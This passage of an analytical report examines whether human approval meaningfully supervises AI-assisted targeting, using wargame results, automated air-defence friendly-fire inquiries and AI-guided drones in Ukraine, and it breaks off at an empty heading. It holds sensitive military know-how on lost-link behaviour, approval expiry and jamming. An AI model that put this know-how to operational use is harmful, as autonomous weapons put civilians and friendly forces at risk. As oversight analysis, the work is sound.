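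Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An operator who spent five seconds on each option would need 25 minutes per problem. Nobody will do that, so the operator chooses from the top of a list the software has ranked. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* describes such lists, often with the program's reasons beside the options. Battle managers said the reasons gave them more confidence, but that confidence is useful only if the reasons are less convincing when the option is bad.

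The most striking result came from DASH 3, where 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those that people made alone (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance, and the Air Force has not published the other tools' scores. *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives further reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training and gave them about 20 pages of unfamiliar material. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the data so that its program could read it, and no tool was ready for operations. The result still shows that software can beat trained people working under pressure on unfamiliar problems, which are common in war.

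The figures from the May 2026 experiment are weaker evidence. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), a captain compares the team's speed with the tool to its speed a week earlier, so part of the gain may come from practice. The Air Force was still analysing its data in July, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026).

A more recent experiment is the most relevant to rules of engagement. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* quotes Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, whose squadron hosted the experiment, as saying that the scenarios included "real-time changes in the rules of engagement". Such changes are a good test of a human-machine team because the operator may remember the new rule while the software keeps ranking options under the old one. But the article does not report how often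 anyone broke a changed rule or how long the software took to apply it.

None of the published DASH results shows how often operators accepted a bad plan. That rate is the most important figure for judging release permission, and the Air Force could probably calculate it, since its researchers recorded what operators did and judged which plans were workable. The experiments show that AI can improve the options a person receives, but without that rate they do not show that the person's approval adds anything.

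### What officers and operators say they trust

Surveys measure what people say about a machine when nothing is at stake. They are cheaper to run than experiments, though, and commanders often talk about trust as though it were the goal.

In surveys, soldiers have been fairly cautious about uncrewed aircraft and AI. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed American troops who call in air strikes from the ground, and reported in 2019 that these troops preferred crewed aircraft to remotely piloted ones, especially when friendly troops were in danger. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed cadets and officers about AI in war. According to Kahn and colleagues, this work shows that some of them trust AI in theory but are conservative about how forces should use and oversee it. One of Lushenko's studies was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge invented systems whose features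 vary. That method can show which features, such as human oversight, make officers say they would trust a weapon, but not whether the same officers would oversee it well.

The West Point study is valuable because it measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. The cadets were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while among civilians those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points. The cadets made far fewer errors than the civilians, but their scepticism does not seem to explain this. Within each group, neither attitude to AI nor knowledge of it predicted whether a person followed wrong advice. The average trust scores were also almost the same, 0.61 for cadets and 0.59 for civilians on a scale from 0 to 1.

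A commander therefore cannot pick good supervisors with a questionnaire about trust, and rising trust is not a good sign by itself. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager in DASH 3, said that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and that this increased her trust in the system. That trust is reasonable when a human will finish the plan, but for a missile launch it is reasonable only if the human can find what the plan gets wrong or leaves out.

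### From the laboratory to combat

None of these experiments tested fighter pilots approving attacks by CCAs. The people, the task and the stakes were different, and these differences do not all bias the results in the same direction.

Pilots should do better than the civilians because they know aircraft, train for years, and have strong reasons not to shoot down friendly aircraft. The gap between cadets and civilians suggests that some of these advantages matter, although the cadets were future army officers with an average age of 22. Pilots also know their own software, while the participants had only one sentence about how well the adviser had been tested.

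Other differences make people look better at catching wrong advice in the laboratory than they would be in combat. The advice in the aircraft-identification experiments was wrong about half the time, so attentive participants had reason to doubt it. A fielded system might be wrong once in a hundred or a thousand times, and people find rare errors hard to catch. The participants also had only one task, were not under fire, and faced no enemy trying to make the false answer look convincing.

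The most serious difference is that the participants could see the aircraft. Kahn and colleagues left the harder pictures out of their analysis of errors because one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice by looking. A pilot attacking beyond visual range usually cannot check it by looking either. The symbol on the screen comes from the same merged data as the software's label, and the pilot may have no other evidence. Even a well-trained, alert pilot then has little basis for judging whether the label is correct. An independent source, such as a controller who knows that an airliner is off course, would help more than another reminder not to trust the software.

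An air force could run a better experiment by having operational pilots fly their own fighter in a simulator while supervising several CCAs, and showing them a few false tracks without warning. Only half the pilots would have an independent source of information. The main obstacle is the number of trials needed. If one track in 50 is false and a pilot approves or refuses 20 attacks per simulated mission, it would take 250 missions to observe 100 decisions about false tracks.

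## Accident investigations of automated air defences

As far as is publicly known, no air force has used a CCA in war, so nobody has had to investigate a wrongful shootdown by one. The best-documented precedent is automated air defence on land and at sea. For decades, computers in these systems have tracked and classified approaching objects while human crews supervised under severe time pressure, with ROE setting out what they may shoot. Some crews have shot down friendly or civilian aircraft, and governments have published at least part of their investigators' findings.

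An air defence crew sits close to its launchers, so jamming is unlikely to cut the crew off from them. The crew is often defending itself, and people may die if it holds fire, whereas holding fire with a CCA may lead only to the loss of the aircraft. A CCA also flies towards its targets instead of waiting for them as a battery does. The accidents are therefore good evidence about identification and approval under pressure, but weaker evidence about what happens when the human loses contact with the weapon.

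### The Tornado, March 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. The board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and statements from American witnesses.

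The battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent towards base. The aircraft's flight path matched the Patriot computer's stored criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, so the crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired.

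The computer had applied its criteria as written. People had made the criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but the board thought they should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. The limits had been badly chosen in advance, and the crew could not have corrected them in a minute.

The Tornado did not answer because its IFF set had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The encrypted mode had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used simpler unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

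The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The board also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that it had no direct connection to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set. A CCA cut off by jamming would be in a similar position, because its sensors would still work but it would lose the outside information that could expose a mistake.

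### The F/A-18, April 2003

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, but the military's public summary did not specify which procedures. The published findings also leave out how long the crews had and what their screens showed.

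*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, examined whether chronic Patriot faults had contributed to the accident. According to the station's reporting, as quoted in the AI Incident Database, operators saw "spurious targets" identified as incoming ballistic missiles. If such a fault misled several crews at once, their agreement was weak evidence that they had identified the target correctly. A shared fault remains a suspicion because the Army's full investigation is not public.

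### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's record in the war. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. The panel judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days.

Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties put the risk to a pilot at about one in 20,000 per flight. But the two friendly aircraft were among 11 targets in the panel's account, so 18% of the targets that crews fired at were friendly. The rates differ so much because friendly flights far outnumbered hostile targets, which is also why a good sensor's "hostile" labels can be unreliable when few tracks are hostile.

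The Defense Science Board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft. The panel recommended more operator oversight and control. SpaceNews summarised this as a finding that the Patriot had too much autonomy.

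Limited operator control is a fair reading of one of the three shortfalls the panel found. The other two were encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) that performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and weak data links that could leave a battery "very much alone". Operators with more control but the same information might well have fired anyway.

In a third incident in the same war, an F-16 pilot learned that a radar had targeted the aircraft, assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. The Sanremo handbook lists being illuminated by radar as one sign of a possible attack, but the radar may belong to a friendly force.

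### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, recorded what the sensors detected. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared those recordings with the crew's memories.

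The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles. The airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, and flew towards the ship.

| Time since radar detection | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Aboard the Vincennes |
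|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 47 | Not given | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| About 3 minutes | 34 | 6,160 feet | An operator reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| About 4 minutes | 29 | 7,000 feet | The captain plans to fire at 20 miles, and an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
| About 5 minutes | 20 | 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire |
| About 6 minutes | 16 | 11,230 feet | Soon afterwards, an operator begins reporting that the aircraft is descending |
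| About 7 minutes | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

The report that the airliner was an F-14 came from an IFF reply in a mode that only military aircraft use. The airliner transmitted only a civilian code throughout its flight. An operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but the equipment that received IFF replies did not automatically follow the selected track. For almost 90 seconds it kept monitoring the area near the airfield, where a military aircraft on the ground may have sent the reply. Aegis never attached the military code to the airliner's track.

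The aircraft also never descended before the missiles hit it. Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced of a threat unconsciously distort information to fit it. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the operator mistook the range, which was falling, for the altitude.

The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, could not show altitude in real time. Rogers relied on an air warfare officer, who could have read the correct altitude from a small display on the console but passed on a false report without checking it.

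The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft harmless from its course, its lack of radar emissions and an F-14's limited ability to attack ships. Two of the frigate's crew remembered identifying it as an airliner and telling a senior officer, who did not remember hearing them.

The officials who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He pointed out that even without the F-14 label, the track would have counted as "unidentified assumed hostile". This default mattered because the crew needed evidence to remove the hostile label, and nearly everything they could learn in seven minutes was ambiguous.

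### Human approval and machine error

People approved the launch in all three shootdowns, so having a human in the loop does not by itself prevent a wrongful attack. Extra approvals did not help either. A second approver adds safety only if they have other evidence or more time. Rogers asked the regional commander for approval to engage, and the commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. But the commander had no usable live data link and could not check the claim that the target was an F-14. The command centre involved in the F/A-18 shootdown may have been no better able to check its target.

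The three cases also do not show that machine error is the main danger. *Time* magazine's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reflected the Vincennes inquiry's finding that Aegis had accurate data and the crew misreported it. Fogarty concluded that the captain might not have fired if the system's data had been the only source.

Letting Aegis fire automatically would not necessarily have saved the airliner, because the system could not identify types of aircraft. Even with correct data, an automatic rule to fire at any "assumed enemy" that approached within ten miles and ignored warnings would have killed the same people. In the Tornado case the label was wrong, but mainly because the aircraft met criteria that people had set too broadly.

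The Vincennes case suggests that software could check an operator's reasons for firing, a use that gets less attention than replacing the operator. If an officer gave "descending" as a reason to fire, a program could check the recorded altitude and raise an alarm if the aircraft was not descending. A CCA could check the pilot's reasons for an approval in the same way, if the pilot had time to state them.

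### Rules as a brake and as permission

The Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role in defending against aircraft. This strictly limited what the crews could fire at, but only if the computer classified targets correctly. Once it had classified a Tornado as a missile, the rules for missiles permitted the crew to destroy it.

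Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado "in following its self-defence rules of engagement". American investigators also found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the rules among the contributory factors, because they were not robust enough to stop the crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified. The board's finding is more useful for preventing another accident, because a crew following the same rules will probably make the same mistake again.

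On the Vincennes, caution delayed the launch but did not prevent it. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. The ship also sent repeated warnings on military and civilian emergency channels. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the civilian one. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. They were intended to protect innocent aircraft, but the crew treated the pilot's silence as a sign of hostility.

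The rules also encouraged early action. After an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark in 1987, commanders received revised ROE, and their superiors emphasised that they need not wait to be shot at. Fogarty judged the attack on the airliner to be within the rules and recommended no change to them.

The Patriot crew fired early because they believed they could be killed if they waited. Ronald Arkin argued that an uncrewed aircraft can wait because no one is aboard, but waiting could still get people killed if the aircraft is protecting a crewed fighter or a city.

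### What changed afterwards

Most of the remedies were meant to give crews better information. After the Tornado inquiry, the Ministry of Defence reported that work had begun on its recommendations, including an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. After the Vincennes inquiry, the defence secretary approved recommendations that included:

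- considering how to show altitude on the large Aegis screens
- finding a way to make the IFF equipment follow the selected track
- flying some target drones like airliners during live missile exercises

These remedies would not have helped a crew that was unaware its equipment had failed, which is what happened 36 years later.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

On 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the findings in detail.

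The cruiser's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at American ships. The cruiser's IFF system and the data link that shared aircraft positions had both been unreliable for weeks, and the people on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the carrier's group.

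Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The crew had targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

The Gettysburg case shared much with the Tornado case, including silent IFF, poor contact with other units, and a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile. But the Navy judged the Gettysburg's commanding officer far more harshly than it had judged Rogers. In 1988 Fogarty judged Rogers by what he had been told, and found that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision by all the information available to him, and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". By that standard, a CCA pilot could be at fault for approving an attack on a track that other data on the network contradicted, even if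 the pilot's display never showed those data.

One Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships too, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Navy also started 15 training initiatives.

### Other shootdowns since 2020

Iran's air defences shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people. In its 2021 report, Iran's civil aviation authority blamed a mobile missile unit whose crew had not realigned its radar after moving. According to the report, the operator could not reach the command centre and fired without the permission that the rules required. Canadian investigators called Iran's account misleading and superficial. If the account is accurate, the rules correctly barred the operator from firing while the link was down, but nothing in the launcher enforced them. Software on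 a collaborative combat aircraft could enforce such a rule.

The most recent cases may not involve automated air defences. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian attacks. CENTCOM blamed Kuwaiti air defences (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026), but sources for Air & Space Forces Magazine suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Valduga reports that the Congressional Research Service lists all three as friendly-fire losses (*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, 2026). On 4 December an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to CBS News (*Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

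Arkin's argument requires a comparison between machines and human crews. If a Kuwaiti pilot did shoot down the F-15Es, that accident would help with the comparison, but investigators have not published a detailed account of either 2026 incident.

### Limits of accident reports

The published reports cover only a handful of cases, and investigators choose what to emphasise in each. The short public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the Gettysburg shootdown to poor training opportunities, backup and cohesion, but omits the faulty IFF and data link described in the longer report. The public has little beyond summaries of the Patriot shootdowns, and the Defense Science Board acknowledged that the data were often insufficient to establish the exact causes.

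Even the Vincennes record lacks the most important console data. Investigators could reconstruct what many operators did at their consoles, but not what the captain and the senior air warfare officer did, because the system did not keep their data in a form that anyone could extract. The published version also omits nearly all of the rules of engagement.

Investigators knew that Flight 655 was an airliner, which makes the right answer look more obvious than it was at the time. The signs that the crew missed now seem important, but an F-14 might have produced several of them too.

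The most serious limit of this evidence is that nobody investigates an accident that a supervisor prevented. The US Department of Defense report is unusual in including some data on ordinary encounters. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times, including at least 125 challenges to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Nobody recorded how many times a crew had believed it was under attack, checked again and held its fire. Without that number, accident reports that show how human supervision fails cannot be used to estimate how often it works.

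## Combat drones under jamming in recent wars

The crews in these accidents never lost contact with their own launchers. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, operators often lose contact with a drone just before it attacks, so both countries have built drones that can continue on their own. The war therefore provides the best available evidence of what control humans keep when the link fails. But most of these drones are small, cheap aircraft that attack ground targets, not jets that fight other jets.

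### What the operator loses first

Jamming overwhelms a radio link with noise. The link may fail for a minute, work for two seconds and fail again, so operators tend to lose control of the drone in stages.

Jamming first takes away the pilot's ability to stop an attack, because an order to stop must arrive before the weapon fires. Suppose the link works briefly once a minute, and the pilot notices a mistake 30 seconds before launch. The order has an even chance of arriving in time. The pilot can go on approving new targets for longer, because a late approval may only delay the attack. If the link stays down, the pilot cannot approve new targets either, and the aircraft has only the limits set beforehand and any permission it already received.

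A weak data link can be more dangerous than a lost one, because the pilot can approve an attack without seeing the current situation. Live video needs far more capacity than a short command, so an approval may still get through after the pilot's picture has frozen. One simple safeguard is to have the aircraft reject any approval based on data more than a few seconds old.

### What an aircraft can do without its operator

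Designers have five basic choices for lost-link behaviour.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The aircraft attacks nothing by mistake | A jammer is enough to remove it from the fight |
| Hold at a set place until the link returns | It can resume the mission quickly | It burns fuel and circles where the enemy can expect it |
| Continue without weapons | It still distracts the enemy and records what its sensors detect | It may provoke an opponent who cannot tell that it will not fire |
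| Continue under an earlier permission | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can cancel the attack |
| Abort the attack | A target that turns out to be civilian survives | So does a real attacker |

Air forces can combine these responses. A CCA might continue an approved attack for 30 seconds, hold for five minutes and then return to base. Air forces must also decide what an aircraft does after aborting an attack. A loitering munition that cannot land usually has to crash somewhere. Since these choices determine whether the aircraft uses force, a commander should make them for each mission under the ROE. If nobody does, the aircraft will follow the default its programmers chose.

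Returning to base has two further risks. An aircraft flying home in silence may look like an attacker to its own side's air defences, as the Tornado did to the Patriot crew in 2003. The aircraft also needs accurate navigation to get home. In December 2011 Iran displayed an American RQ-170, an unarmed stealth reconnaissance drone, apparently almost intact. American officials said its operators had lost control of it, and blamed a malfunction. Iran credited its electronic warfare forces, and an Iranian engineer told an American newspaper that false satellite signals had made the drone land in Iran as if it were at its home base.

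Neither government published enough evidence to settle the matter. The engineer's account is doubtful, because military satellite signals are encrypted and much harder to imitate than civilian ones. But if it is true, the enemy got the drone because of how it was programmed to behave after losing its control link.

Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones can navigate without satellites by comparing camera images of roads and rivers with stored pictures (Euromaidan Press, *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system*, 2026). This method would also help an aircraft stay inside a boundary on a map, but it would help less in the hypothetical mission over the strait, because open water has no landmarks.

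### How long a permission should last

In the ten minutes between the pilot's permission and the CCA's shot over the strait, the target can cover 150 kilometres at 250 metres per second, and an airliner can cover 138 kilometres at 230 metres per second. An airliner too far away to appear on the pilot's display at 15:10 could be beside the target at 15:20.

An aircraft that flies at speed *v* for time *t* can end up anywhere in a circle with an area of π(*vt*)², so doubling the time quadruples the area. After the 45 seconds between approval and launch in the original example, the circle covers about 400 square kilometres. After ten minutes it covers about 71,000, roughly the area of the Republic of Ireland. The CCA's radar may have followed the target throughout, but the pilot also based the approval on what was near the target, and that information is no longer useful.

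One answer is to make approvals expire. Suppose the display shows no airliner within 100 kilometres of the centre of the patrol area, which has a radius of 40 kilometres. Any airliner is then at least 60 kilometres outside the area and needs about 260 seconds to reach it. If the missile may fly for 60 seconds, the CCA must fire within 200 seconds of the approval. In general:

latest launch after approval = clear distance / airliner speed − missile flight time

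Reducing the area's radius to 20 kilometres raises the clear distance to 80 kilometres and the time limit to about 290 seconds. But a fighter at the centre can then leave the area in 80 seconds instead of 160, so the CCA will have to give up more valid attacks.

An expiry time does not correct a label that was already wrong at 15:10, so it works better with other conditions. For example, the approval could also lapse if the radar loses the track, or if another aircraft comes close enough for the software to confuse the two. A run-time monitor could enforce all these conditions without a data link.

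### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack

In a common Ukrainian design, a person chooses the target and software flies the drone over the last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a demonstration by a Ukrainian manufacturer, The Fourth Law. A pilot flew a small first-person-view (FPV) drone using its camera feed and selected an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. After a red flash showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the controls and the drone flew itself to the car.

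The software takes over for the last 500 metres, which a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in 18 seconds. The permission is therefore only seconds old, and the pilot has seen the target through the drone's own camera, so outdated permission is a much smaller problem than it is for a CCA. The demonstration is good evidence that the software can follow a single car, but NPR's report mentions no jamming and no second car that the software could have confused with the first.

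CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) reports that software could recognise targets from an average of one kilometre in combat, up from 300 metres, and from two kilometres in the best conditions. At such distances the operator may be unable to check the software's choice. Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a report for Radio Svoboda, quote someone who praises the software because it spots a target a kilometre away that the operator may not see at all. In such a case the operator still permits the attack, but sees the target only as a box that the software has drawn on the screen.

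Figures on the use of AI-guided drones are rough. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. According to Breaking Defense, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in March 2025 that the Ukrainian military aimed to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year. Trench Art, a publication about the war, wrote in July 2026 that AI guidance had spread widely among FPV drones in 2025 and among medium-range drones in 2026.

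The largest recent figure comes from *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes. According to one unnamed defence source, Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometres, and Janes describes its optical system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The article does not specify whether people chose the individual targets, so the strikes could have been semi-autonomous or autonomous.

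Rozouvan also cites a Russian security source, who told the state news agency Tass that most of Ukraine's drones fly pre-programmed routes and that operators still control some of those sent against high-value targets. Both sides describe long flights without an operator. People still choose the target when a drone follows a stored route to stored coordinates, but neither source clearly distinguishes such drones from those whose software picks a target on arrival.

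### Hit rates

Supporters of AI guidance often cite hit rates as evidence that it defeats jamming. The Christian Science Monitor repeated figures that a Ukrainian official gave Reuters in July 2024, and CSIS collected others in interviews. Kirichenko (2025) gave a third set in an article for the US Army War College.

| Date | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | An official's prediction |
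| March 2025 | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |
| October 2025 | 30–50% | About 80% | Stated as a result |

In October 2025, Kirichenko reported as achieved the same figures that the official had predicted. Kirichenko may have had new evidence, or people may have repeated the forecast until it was taken as fact. How much drones improved depends heavily on the starting hit rate. A rise from 50% to 80% makes a drone 1.6 times as likely to hit, while a rise from 10% to 80% makes it eight times as likely.

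AI guidance plausibly helps a great deal, because it removes the need for a link when jamming is worst. But a hit rate does not show whether the drone hit the right target. CSIS notes that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius", not at an exact point on the target. A strike might even count as a success if the drone had switched from an army truck to a civilian one.

### Russian drones with and without a link

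Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, also finishes an attack after its operator has locked on to a target. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, describes the software as following a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognising the kind of object. The software may therefore switch to a bus that passes in front of a locked army truck. This method is widely used. CSIS cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025 alone.

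The V2U, another Russian loitering munition, appears to leave the choice of target to software. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, wrote in June that drones with machine learning still needed guidance from an operator and generally some communication. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried modems for mobile phone networks. Those it intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link, according to CSIS, but did have a computer able to run image-recognition software.

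The missing modem is the strongest part of this evidence, because a drone with no receiver cannot take orders in flight. Accounts of how V2Us behave are weaker evidence. CSIS describes a reported incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. CSIS treats this as a sign that the drones chose targets themselves, but a person may have redirected them. The incident happened before the modems disappeared, and Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, an operator can fly a V2U over the mobile network.

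Calibre Defence also explains why a V2U would struggle to follow even a well-written target list. Armoured vehicles and howitzers look unlike anything else on the battlefield, but both armies move many of their soldiers in civilian vehicles. Software could identify such a vehicle as military only if it saw uniformed soldiers getting in. A rule that allows attacks only on armour would spare civilian cars but miss much of the enemy's transport, so commanders will be tempted to loosen it.

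### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times investigated the attack, and other outlets summarised its report. The newspaper's sources were Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, writes that Russian forces sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software selected propane tanks as its target. The drone missed them and hit a wall, and the explosion killed people sheltering nearby.

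Investigators found no antenna in the drone's wreckage, though an explosion can destroy one. They had also examined wrecks from several other attacks and believed they could prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that the drone's object-recognition software was unencrypted and still readable. This is better evidence than a statement from an army or a manufacturer, although one side in the war collected it. It supports the claim that the drone could pick a target without a link, but it is weaker evidence of what the software detected in its last seconds.

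Headlines such as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) slightly overstate the facts. If the operators selected the tanks at this petrol station as a group and the software only chose among them, the drone would arguably count as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. If they sent it to attack any propane tank in the area, it would be autonomous. In either case, a person made the most important decision before launch, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city.

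The claim that these were the first such civilian deaths is also uncertain. CSIS had already written in April 2026 that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. The Zaporizhzhia attack may be only the first for which investigators had a wreck to examine.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many news reports have called a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, the first autonomous weapon to kill someone. They relied on a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo. The panel described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which forces allied with Libya's UN-recognised government pursued Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops. It wrote that uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and "remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed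 to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

The passage does not establish that a Kargu-2 chose and attacked a person by itself. The word "or" leaves open which kind of aircraft carried out any given attack, and the phrase about programming describes what the weapons could do. The panel's two paragraphs on these drones give no date, place or casualties for any particular Kargu-2 attack. The sources footnoted for this part of the report include confidential military sources, UN reporting, think-tank papers and social media commentary.

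The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. As a company under suspicion, STM had a strong reason to deny this, and the legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu describes the drone as able to work either autonomously or under manual control. The panel's account is good evidence that these drones were in Libya, but it does not reliably show how their users operated them.

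Nasu argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the legal question is whether the drone could be used in its operating conditions without violating the law of armed conflict, not who died first. Commanders could avoid most of the problem of telling soldiers from civilians by sending it only where they expect no civilians and have taken all feasible precautions to keep them away. On this view, the law does not require a person to judge each target at the moment of attack.

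This is the strongest case for relying on prior limits, but Nasu acknowledges that it can fail. An area without civilians may still contain soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, and the panel described attacks on retreating troops. Nasu thinks that using a drone known to be unable to spare such people may amount to an order to take no prisoners, which the law forbids. In air combat, surrender is rarer, but keeping civilians out of the area is harder, as the shooting down of Iran Air 655 showed.

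### Munitions that home in on radar

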